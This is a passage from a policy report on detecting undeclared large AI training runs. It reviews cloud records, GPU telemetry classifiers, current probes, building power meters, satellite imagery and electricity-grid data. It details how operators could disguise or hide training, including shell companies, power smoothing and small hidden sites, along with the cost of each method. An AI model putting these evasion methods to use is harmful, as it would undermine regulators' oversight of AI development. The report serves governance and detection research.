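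The assumption about identity is the hardest to satisfy. The second algorithm starts with a customer's name or number, so it can add up jobs at two providers only if both know they are dealing with the same customer. Seferis and Fist propose that providers protect privacy by sharing coded identifiers instead of legal names. But the codes match only if each provider has traced its customer to the same ultimate owner, and shell companies make that difficult. For runs split into successive jobs, identifying the owner matters more than anything in the algorithm itself, because the algorithm would not add together two halves of a run that appeared under companies with no visible connection.

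Split runs are much easier to detect when they stay within a single provider. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a provider to detect a run spread across its own data centres, because it can see all the traffic and bills. Using several accounts in different names would still make detection harder, but the provider could check whether the accounts' machines were communicating.

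Seferis and Fist also assume that developers are impatient and will want a model within about 18 months. They regard a method that stretches training to three years or more as "effectively safe", since the rest of the field will have moved on. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep a secret project away from the frontier, but a registration law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also cover a developer that takes four years to pass it. Providers would have to keep usage records for the whole period to detect such a run.

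### Customers who are always above the thresholds

Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs. They think the added burden is small, because only a few companies can afford frontier training and a regulator could inspect them all. However, the speed threshold their rule implies would cover many more companies. For example, Tan reports that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre for financial and scientific AI. If these were B200s, the cluster ran at about twice the threshold speed, yet Tan considers it far too small to train a new frontier model.

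Thresholds would not help detect new training runs by the largest customers. A company that trains models and serves them to millions of users would exceed every threshold every day, so it would be flagged whether or not it had started a new run.

A provider could instead compare such a customer's total usage with the jobs it has declared and ask about the difference. This works less well when the hidden run is a small share of the total. A customer running 200,000 H100s all year at 40% utilisation uses about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so an undisclosed run of 10^26 FLOP would be 4% of its usage.

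Measurements may not be accurate enough to find it. The forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes a small test on two older Nvidia chips. The best estimator used power draw and data traffic but not code, and its median error was 10.4%. On jobs designed to mislead it, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. Errors on many separate jobs would partly cancel out, but if they were all in the same direction, a 10% error on this customer's total would be enough to hide two undisclosed runs.

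Cloud records are therefore most useful for checking mid-sized customers. A start-up that rented 29,000 chips for 100 days and does not appear on a list of frontier developers would clearly need to explain what it used them for. An unreported extra run by a registered developer is much harder to catch this way. For companies that train on their own chips, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

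### Whether anyone does this

No provider or regulator appears to run a system like the one Seferis and Fist describe. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers are running, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on patterns in their clusters' workloads, but for business purposes such as using hardware more efficiently.

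In June 2026, American cloud providers had no binding duty even to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. The November export rule doesn't require providers to add up a customer's training jobs or compare totals with other providers.

Intelligence agencies may see more than regulators do. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. The public doesn't know whether any agency uses that power to look for training runs, and a state office that registers AI developers probably wouldn't receive any results.

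Heim and colleagues note that a shared system could also conflict with antitrust law, because competing providers would be exchanging details about their customers. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but courts give less protection to information that people have handed to a company. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that this may leave usage figures less protected than encrypted content. It also warns that a provider with no reason of its own to monitor customers may count as a government agent, so the Fourth Amendment could restrict its monitoring too.

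A regulator that already suspects a particular developer could avoid most of these problems by asking the cloud provider for that developer's bookings and hours, much as a tax authority audits selected returns. The regulator would need legal power to demand the records, but not a shared database or an algorithm. Providers keep records only as long as regulations or their own business needs require, so a request made years after the training run may come too late.

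## Telling training from other work by power draw and chip measurements

Cloud records can't reliably distinguish training a model from serving it to users. An inspector can instead take physical measurements of the chips, such as their power draw, without reading anyone's code or data. Workload classification uses these measurements to infer whether the chips are training a model, running one, or doing other work.

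Four studies from 2026 tested ways to tell training from other work, using measurements that ranged from counters inside the chip to an electricity meter for a whole building. They detected nearly all undisguised training and most disguised training. However, three of them used between one and eight chips at a time, and the fourth used simulated data. All four methods work only on a cluster that the regulator already knows about.

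### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of ordinary training, the chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange updates. In a large run, a step takes roughly a second and thousands of chips go through it together, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with each step.

Engineers have seen this pattern at several scales. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), the power draw of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model looks like a square wave, with regular drops on all eight. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power draw of large clusters may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second at the end of a training step.

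Serving users rarely produces such a regular pattern, because requests arrive at irregular times and the servers keep changing which ones they process together. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that fewer servers may need to work in step, which makes the power swings smaller.

At least one electricity company has found a similar rhythm by accident. Dominion, which supplies northern Virginia, had about a year of detailed grid measurements containing power swings at roughly 0.40 hertz, or one every two and a half seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the swings first looked like a grid stability problem but turned out to come from a data centre's workload. This is good field evidence that instruments outside a building can detect such a cycle, though it doesn't prove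 that the computers were training a model.

### Counters inside the chip

Every recent Nvidia GPU reports telemetry, including its power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026) tested whether these readings are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine counters once a second on nine types of GPU. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 trained models, 352 used finished models, and 185 did other work such as cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation.

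They then built a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among several hundred decision trees. On runs it had not been trained on, it classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. When they left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier still got at least 99% of that model's windows right.

A 3.1% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip that never trained anything would produce about 90 false flags a day if the errors were spread evenly. In practice the errors would probably cluster on particular kinds of work, so most customers would get fewer false flags and a few would get many more.

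Rahman and Tajdari also acted as both attacker and defender over five rounds, inventing 20 families of disguise and retraining the classifier after each round. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. Its detection rate averaged about 92% on disguises it had not been trained on, but was only 43–87% on the hardest ones, which came from an attacker who had studied the classifier's inner workings. Disguised training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or more, which is encouraging because any reportable run needs many chips.

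These results are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even the H100 has no tamper-evident log of its own use. They explore another check in which an outsider sends the chip a timed task, and a late answer suggests the chip was busy with something else. This can show that a chip is in use but not what it is doing, and they present it as a rough indicator rather than proof.

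Telemetry is more useful to a cloud provider than to a regulator because the provider normally controls the host, so a customer can disguise the work but can't rewrite the readings. The readings could help the provider check jobs that its records flag as possible training. A company that owns its chips could rewrite the readings, and so could a customer who rents whole machines and runs its own system software on them. Rahman and Tajdari accept that monitoring a hardware owner would require tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software.

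### A probe on the power cable

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the electric current going into the chip. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They recorded five seconds at a time, taking about ten million readings a second.

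The researchers made 1,610 recordings. Of these, 930 showed undisguised work, covering training and running 17 open-weight language models as well as 25 non-AI workloads. The other 680 showed training that the researchers had tried to disguise in four ways. On the undisguised recordings, the classifier separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current when the chip updated the weights, because moving data limits the chip's speed during that step.

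The researchers tested the classifier on each of the four disguises without training it on that one. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looked specifically for the dip raised the fourth result to at least 98%. Writing that rule required knowing what the disguise looked like, so the lower figures are a better guide to how the method would perform against an unfamiliar disguise.

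Disguising the training slowed it by 28–69%. A 100-day run would take 139 to 326 days, or need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in 100 days. A $140 million run would cost roughly $195 million to $455 million. The disguise that was hardest to detect also limited how much of the model the operator could change, so it is a poor way to train a new model from scratch.

### Recording only what is allowed

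A classifier trained on known disguises may miss one that nobody thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tries to avoid this by giving the detector no examples of training workloads. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the chip's supply current during that permitted work, and the detector later flags any current that looks different.

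Kimpson used one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted activity was reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Every second, the detector scored how unusual the latest five-second window was, and it raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold. In recordings from a separate day, it caught all 188 short episodes of training that occurred among permitted activity. An alarm was already on when 47 of these episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

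These are the best results of the four studies, but the task was unusually narrow. All the AI work used one small model of 168 million parameters, while a commercial data centre may run hundreds of models under constantly changing demand. Inspectors would have to record every declared type of work more than once. When Kimpson built a reference from a few minutes of answer generation on one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

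Mistakes in the recordings can also stop the detector from working without anyone noticing. In one test, an incomplete set of recordings pushed the alarm threshold too high. The detector then missed all 188 episodes, but it seemed to be working because it raised no false alarms. Kimpson suggests checking for this failure by running known training jobs. The faulty detector flagged only 0.17% of such a job. The check is less reliable if the operator has deliberately corrupted the recordings, so inspectors would need to control what runs on the chip during recording.

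The November study also shows that a detector can perform badly on recordings from a different experiment, even when the GPU is of the same type. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions of their classifier, and Kimpson ran both on the new recordings. One flagged every window in which the chip was reading users' prompts, which is a permitted activity. The other flagged few of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The two experiments used different sampling rates and workloads, which may explain much of the failure, but a regulator would also have to use a detector in conditions that its designers had not tested.

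### False alarms on 10,000 chips

If a regulator watched 10,000 GPUs separately and each gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, there would be about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day, which is more than any inspectorate could look into one by one.

The true rate could be very different, because one alarm is too few to estimate it precisely. If alarms occur independently, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from one every 350 hours to one every 1.6 hours. For 10,000 chips, that is about 700 to 150,000 false alarms a day.

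Even this range is too optimistic for busy chips. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm came during that time. It generated answers for only 0.475 hours. There were no false alarms in that time, but Kimpson calculates that the data are compatible with up to 6.3 an hour. On 10,000 chips serving users around the clock, that rate would produce 1.5 million false alarms a day.

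A regulator could cut these numbers drastically by ignoring isolated alarms. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at the same time. In Kimpson's test, the idle GPU spent at most about 0.1% of the time in alarm, so if false alarms were independent, at most about ten of 10,000 idle chips would be in alarm on average. But they may not be independent. If a company starts serving a new model that is missing from the reference recordings, every chip running it could trigger a false alarm together.

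### A meter for the whole building

A meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes, and a regulator could keep it out of the operator's control. But it would measure the combined power draw of everything inside, which makes a single training run hard to pick out. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a detector for such a meter and tested it on simulated data.

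The frequency of a real training run's power oscillations drifts over time. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheated GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. This drift makes it harder to detect training by looking for a strong oscillation at one frequency. In the simulations, a detector that did this caught 98% of runs with a steady frequency but only 23% of runs whose frequency typically drifted by 0.4 hertz.

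The October detector follows the frequency as it moves, using a technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

1. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping windows of 16 seconds.
2. In each window, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. It tries to draw a path through the windows, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains points for strong oscillations and loses points for jumping between frequencies.
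4. It flags training if the best path scores above a threshold.

The score is:

score = the largest value, over all paths, of (sum of L − sum of J) ÷ N

Here N is the number of windows. L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the oscillation's strength at the chosen frequency to the median for that window. J is the number of 0.0625-hertz steps the path moves from one window to the next.

A path that stays on an oscillation 20 times stronger than the median scores about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. If the frequency moves by one step every window, the path loses about one point and scores 2.0, still above the threshold of about 0.91. In the study's example of a site serving users, no strong oscillation lasted long enough to follow, so the best path scored only 0.73.

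With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute recording, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, the detection rate fell to 32%.

Operators' existing meters may be too slow for this detector. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a working cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, in which each rack's power supply averages its readings over one second and logs them only every few seconds. Those logs would be of little use to a regulator. Some grid instruments take 30 or 60 readings a second, which is easily fast enough.

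### What hiding from the meter costs

A 1% false-alarm rate per recording would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the results of successive recordings into one test designed to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the test gave three false alarms, consistent with that target.

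The researchers then tried eight types of disguise at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the detector still identified at least 95% of five-minute recordings of training. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of recordings, but a training run lasts for weeks, and the combined test detected 87% of runs using that disguise within a day.

Watching for longer would hardly improve the 87% detection rate, because 25 of the 200 simulated runs that used the strongest disguise would have escaped this test however long it continued. That rate is also an average over runs with different characteristics, so an operator who knew which conditions most favoured evasion could escape detection more often.

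In a separate experiment, Kimpson and colleagues trained a real language model of 30 million parameters to measure how much extra computation hiding requires. The disguised runs needed 93–267% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same quality. Within six hours, the test caught every run that used the more demanding disguise, but it never caught some of the runs that used the 93% one. Tuning the training settings cut the lower figure to 81%.

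A 93–267% penalty would raise the cost of a $140 million training run to about $270–510 million. The extra chip-hours would also appear on a cloud provider's bill. But the penalty was measured on a tiny model, and nobody knows whether it holds for a frontier model, which is tens of thousands of times larger.

The detection rates have a similar weakness because they rely on simulations. The simulated training comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They based it on published measurements but had no public data from a large AI facility to check it against. Kimpson and colleagues built their own simulation of serving users and have not compared it with real recordings. The main training run also took up 90% of the simulated site's AI workload. An undisclosed run on 29,000 of a developer's 200,000 chips would be only 14.5% of the total,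 and would be much harder to detect if the developer were openly training other models at the same time.

### Other rhythms, and missing ones

An oscillation in the power supply doesn't prove that a model is being trained. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar cycle, including a non-AI program, a power controller and a service that received its requests in regular bursts. Classifiers more elaborate than the path-following detector still labelled at least 97% of the recordings for each load as training. A better classifier could not fix this completely, because no meter can distinguish two activities that draw power in exactly the same way.

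The reverse problem, training that doesn't look like training from its power draw, may be more serious. Large power swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so operators have good reasons to remove them. At the cluster with 83,000 chips, software smoothing eliminated the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built a 10-kilowatt energy store that sits in the rack and limits how fast the power drawn from the grid can change (*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*). It works with any training job, and its parts cost $3,500.

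Smoothing the power draw can weaken or remove the signal with a much smaller penalty, so 93–267% is not the minimum for avoiding detection. Operators may also smooth their power draw for innocent reasons. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test energy storage large enough to flatten the load. They suggest metering the power between the storage and the chips, or measuring the power flowing into and out of the storage, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, though, the regulator would again have to install equipment close to the chips. Neither measurement would help against smoothing by software on the chips themselves.

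Grid rules may make smoothing more common. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, limits the power swings of large sites to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, which covers the whole band the October detector searches. The limit doesn't increase with a site's size, so a 40-megawatt cluster could still vary by about a quarter of its load, but a 400-megawatt one by only about 2.5%.

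### From training to a reportable run

The laws in Europe and the American states allow companies to train models, and a large developer may do so every day. Detecting training on a cluster is useful if its owner claims the cluster only serves users. Otherwise, the regulator needs to know how much computation went into each model.

Total power use is only a loose guide to what work a chip is doing. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format and the data, and it varied about 25-fold in measurements on an Nvidia A100. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation could go unnoticed if an inspector had a perfect power meter and already knew that the declared work had taken place. In the worst case, the upper limit was 1.16 times what the machine could have done at full speed in the declared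 number format. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity.

At full speed, 29,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the A100 figures carried over, power readings alone could miss up to 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The constructed schedule would hide about 10^26 FLOP, enough to reach the American state threshold.

Extra access lowers the fraction to 0.059 under the tightest set of restrictions considered, which includes an inspector who can rerun the declared work under known conditions. On the same cluster, that is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the state threshold but still above the European one. Inspectors would need the operator's cooperation to achieve this, and an operator who cooperated that fully could probably hand over its training logs as well.

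### Who could install the meters

Data-centre owners can put meters on their own equipment, and cloud providers can read the counters on machines they control, as far as their contracts and privacy promises allow. Regulators appear to have no comparable right. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California, New York and Illinois seem to let them attach instruments to a company's chips or buildings.

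The studies were mostly written for a different arrangement, such as an international agreement under which operators accept inspectors and restrictions on training. Kimpson's November method would need operators to declare every type of work their chips do, which none of these laws requires. Gargiulo and Kulp say probes would need their own regulation, physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. That would be a big step for an authority as small as New York's new AI office.

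Electricity companies are in a much stronger position because they can set conditions before connecting a large site. Southern Company also monitors large loads after they start operating. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, adopted its first standards for large computing sites on 26 October 2026, though Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that the standards are not yet enforceable. These rules are meant to keep the grid stable and don't make utilities responsible for finding out what the computers are doing.

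Grid companies may therefore be the first to have readings detailed enough for the October method. An AI regulator would still need a legal way to obtain them and to know which site to ask about.

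## Finding undeclared data centres from satellites, permits and the power grid

Regulators can meter a data centre's power use only if they know where it is. A covert project that owns its chips leaves no cloud records, so regulators have to start by looking for its building and electricity supply. Large AI data centres are easy to spot, and researchers have measured nearly a hundred of them from satellite images and public documents. Data centres below about 10 megawatts look much like other commercial buildings from above, so electricity records are better evidence. However, those records belong to utilities rather than AI regulators.

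### How analysts find a large site

The research group Epoch AI publishes a catalogue of AI data centres. In late November 2026, the catalogue covered 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search usually starts with company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. The New York Times, for example, first alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Once they knew the county, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Sometimes they find sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

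A data hall can look like a warehouse or a factory from above. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A big building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Substations are harder to spot in China and the United Arab Emirates, where they are often indoors.

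Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images with pixels no more than about 30 centimetres across. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so checking one suspicious site is cheap, but photographing a whole country in that detail would be expensive.

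Permits give details that satellite images can't. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of its generators. The application may also include the owner's name, blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Not every local authority puts these documents online, and plans change after companies file them. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with official announcements for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and for xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found enough discrepancies to warn against relying on permits and company timelines alone.

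### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the computing inside. Epoch AI estimates the power of the computing equipment, called IT power, as:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from those details. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

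The next step is to estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 69,000 of them. The same site could hold only about 49,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but they would have the computing power of about 110,000 H100s. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so unless the company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the opening date and from estimates of which chips the owner has bought.

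Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s. The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts and capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. That estimate uses satellite images and company disclosures, without the kind of regulatory filings available in Omaha.

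About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 69,000-chip example, that is a range of roughly 49,000 to 96,000 chips. Errors can be much bigger when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and calculated a power of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

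These estimates can show whether a site could complete a reportable run, but not whether it did. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, for example, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in under three days. Epoch AI also sometimes can't tell who is using a site, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from data-centre owners under agreements that are often secret.

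### What the catalogue misses

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) had estimated that an earlier version covered about 15% of 20.2 million AI chips. The coverage has clearly grown, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because one is a share of computing power and the other is a share of chips.

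Neither percentage is a detection rate. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on those that opened in 2024 or later, so much of the missing capacity may be in buildings it never tried to catalogue. The percentages could also overstate how well the method works, since many of the catalogued sites were already in the news or in public databases. Nobody has tested how many deliberately hidden data centres the same researchers would find.

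Epoch AI acknowledges that obscure sites may escape its search, especially those below 100 megawatts. A cluster that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days draws about 40 megawatts. An analyst would probably recognise a site of that size in a satellite image, but would first have to examine an image of the right place.

### Why 10 megawatts is the usual limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, mainly because of cooling. A data centre of around 10 megawatts typically has large water-cooled plants and rows of cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5–10 megawatts. Its computers may need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, so the towers can stand beside a small building. This is unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have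 a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Operators of 1-megawatt data centres more often use air-cooled chillers, which also cool hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. About 3% of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings, or roughly 180,000, have central chillers. A 100-kilowatt data centre fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air-conditioning on 43% of commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million.

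The evidence for a limit of exactly 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, and the sample had no sites between that and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be lower. Larger sites could also be missed. Amazon's standard data halls have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says that one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

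Searching a whole country would also require a very low false-alarm rate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of American commercial buildings, investigators would have about 5,900 to check.

Satellite detection weakens below 10 megawatts, which is a problem for the existing laws. At 1.4 kilowatts each, about 7,000 H100s fit within that limit. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in six weeks and a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over 13 months. A run that passes the European threshold can therefore easily take place in a building that satellite analysts would overlook.

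Deliberate concealment would make data centres harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if their owners are trying to hide them. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, and they say the subject needs more research.

Infrared images may help find larger data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. The British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu advertises that these images can show a site starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. This is a vendor's claim about sites its customers already know, so it provides little evidence that the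 images can help find new ones.

### Power generated on site

A data centre with its own power station may draw little or nothing from the grid, so the utility's meter readings may not reveal it. At a large site, though, gas turbines are bigger than backup generators and have tall exhaust stacks that show up in satellite images. American operators also normally need an air-quality permit for the turbines. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI used turbine permits in its research on the New Albany site, which it estimated at 691 megawatts. Epoch AI expects almost all data centres to connect to the grid eventually, even if they start on their own power to open sooner.

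A data centre hidden in an existing factory with its own power plant is harder to detect because the factory has a legitimate reason for its turbines and permits. Diverting electricity to hidden chips would still reduce either the factory's output or the power it sells to the grid, both of which leave records. No one has tested how easily an investigator could find a small site that is not connected to the grid.

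### A 16-chip site on the electricity bill

Small sites matter because developers may be able to use distributed training to spread one run across many of them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, November 2026) examines whether electricity data could reveal such sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, which is about the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

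Each H100 uses about 1 kilowatt in practice, including its share of the server's power, so 16 use about 16 kilowatts. Parshall adds 60% for cooling, for a total of about 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so a 16-chip site on a domestic supply would use as much electricity as about 20 homes, all year round, and would stand out immediately.

Commercial supplies offer more cover, but not much. Parshall estimates that 943,000 American commercial buildings, or 16% of the total, use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most of them close at night. Utilities measure how steady a customer's demand is with the load factor:

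load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand

A typical business has a load factor (average power use divided by peak use) of about 0.5, while a site that trains AI models round the clock is close to 1. Researchers recorded meter data from 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, and only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a model of the whole American building stock, about eight of 492,000 such buildings did.

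These two results differ more than they appear to. If the measured share of 0.8% applied to all 492,000 buildings, about 3,700 would pass the test rather than eight. The measured sample was mostly university and public buildings, so it is a poor guide to the country as a whole. Inspectors could still manage a list of 3,700, and many of the buildings on it, such as telephone exchanges and cold stores, would be easy to explain. A bigger weakness is that both figures leave out buildings using 25–50 kilowatts, the range a 16-chip site would fall in.

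About 85% of American commercial customers have smart meters that record their electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is detailed enough for this test. A utility could also use instruments on the feeder lines that carry power out of substations to look for the sudden 26-kilowatt rise when a site switches on. At one substation meter with a load of only about 1 megawatt, this rise was seven or eight times the background noise at night, but ordinary daytime changes of 30–53 kilowatts could hide it.

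False alarms currently make feeder monitoring impractical for a nationwide search. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines. At one false alarm per line per day, utilities would face 6 million a month.

### Sites behind a bigger customer's meter

Neither test works well if the chips share a meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes that a covert project would look for a host that uses at least five times as much electricity as the chips, since their consumption would be noticeable at a smaller one. About 235,000 American sites are big enough to host 16 chips, but fewer than a thousand could host 2,048.

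Inspectors would have to visit some of these places in person. Parshall calculates how many random inspections they would need to find at least one site belonging to a covert run. As long as nobody has to visit the same place twice, the formula is:

inspections a year = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ (2 × d)

N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of sites in the run, and g is the desired chance of finding at least one site. d is the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds, and the 2 reflects a run lasting two years.

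A 10^26 FLOP run would need about 131 sites of 16 chips. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit about 2.3% of the 235,000 possible hosts over the two years, or about 2,650 a year. This small sample is enough because they need to find only one of the 131 sites. The chance of finding one in the first year would be about 77%.

| Total training computation | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites | Site size unknown |
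|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,100 a year (13 sites) | 8,200 (2) | 330 (1) | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,650 (131) | 1,630 (18) | 330 (1) | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 270 (1,313) | 180 (174) | 80 (12) | 800 |

The last column is the most realistic, because the first three assume that inspectors know how big the hidden sites are, which they normally wouldn't. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Searching for 10^26 FLOP runs would take less than a quarter of that effort, but searching for 10^25 FLOP runs would take more than all of it.

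These figures assume that every visit to the right host succeeds. If half the visits failed, most of the numbers would double, but the search for a single 2,048-chip site would need 1,525 inspections a year instead of about 330. Repeat visits may help less than the calculation suggests, because the next inspector would probably miss the same chips. Parshall also assumes that the electricity data are accurate, that sites draw their power from the grid, and that declared data centres are inspected separately. The building counts cover the United States, so the 10^25 row can't be applied directly to Europe.

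Parshall's estimates make a good case that splitting a run over many small sites is not an easy way to avoid detection. But they are for an inspection programme under a treaty. For a state with only a registration law, even 6,700 visits a year to businesses with no known connection to AI would be drastic.

### What utilities have already caught

Utilities have found many hidden loads of about this size, mostly cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines. Parshall used an AI model to write the appendix that collects these cases from utility documents and news reports, so some details may be wrong.

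By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 97 megawatts. That was about 1.6% of the electricity the utility BC Hydro sold in the province. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites, based on police records of the lamps growers used. If ventilation and cooling are also counted, each site would have used more electricity, so the same total would imply only about 1,200 to 1,700 sites.

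BC Hydro installed smart meters and says it cut electricity thefts by more than 80%, although an opposition politician disputed its figures at the time. It also built a system with 9,116 measuring points to compare the power entering each feeder line with the total on its customers' meters. A gap suggested somebody was taking electricity without paying. The comparison started only in late 2014 or 2015, after thefts had been falling for several years, so smart meters and other analysis must account for much of the improvement.

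The comparison doesn't reveal a covert project that pays for its electricity, because the project's consumption appears on both sides of the calculation and leaves no gap.

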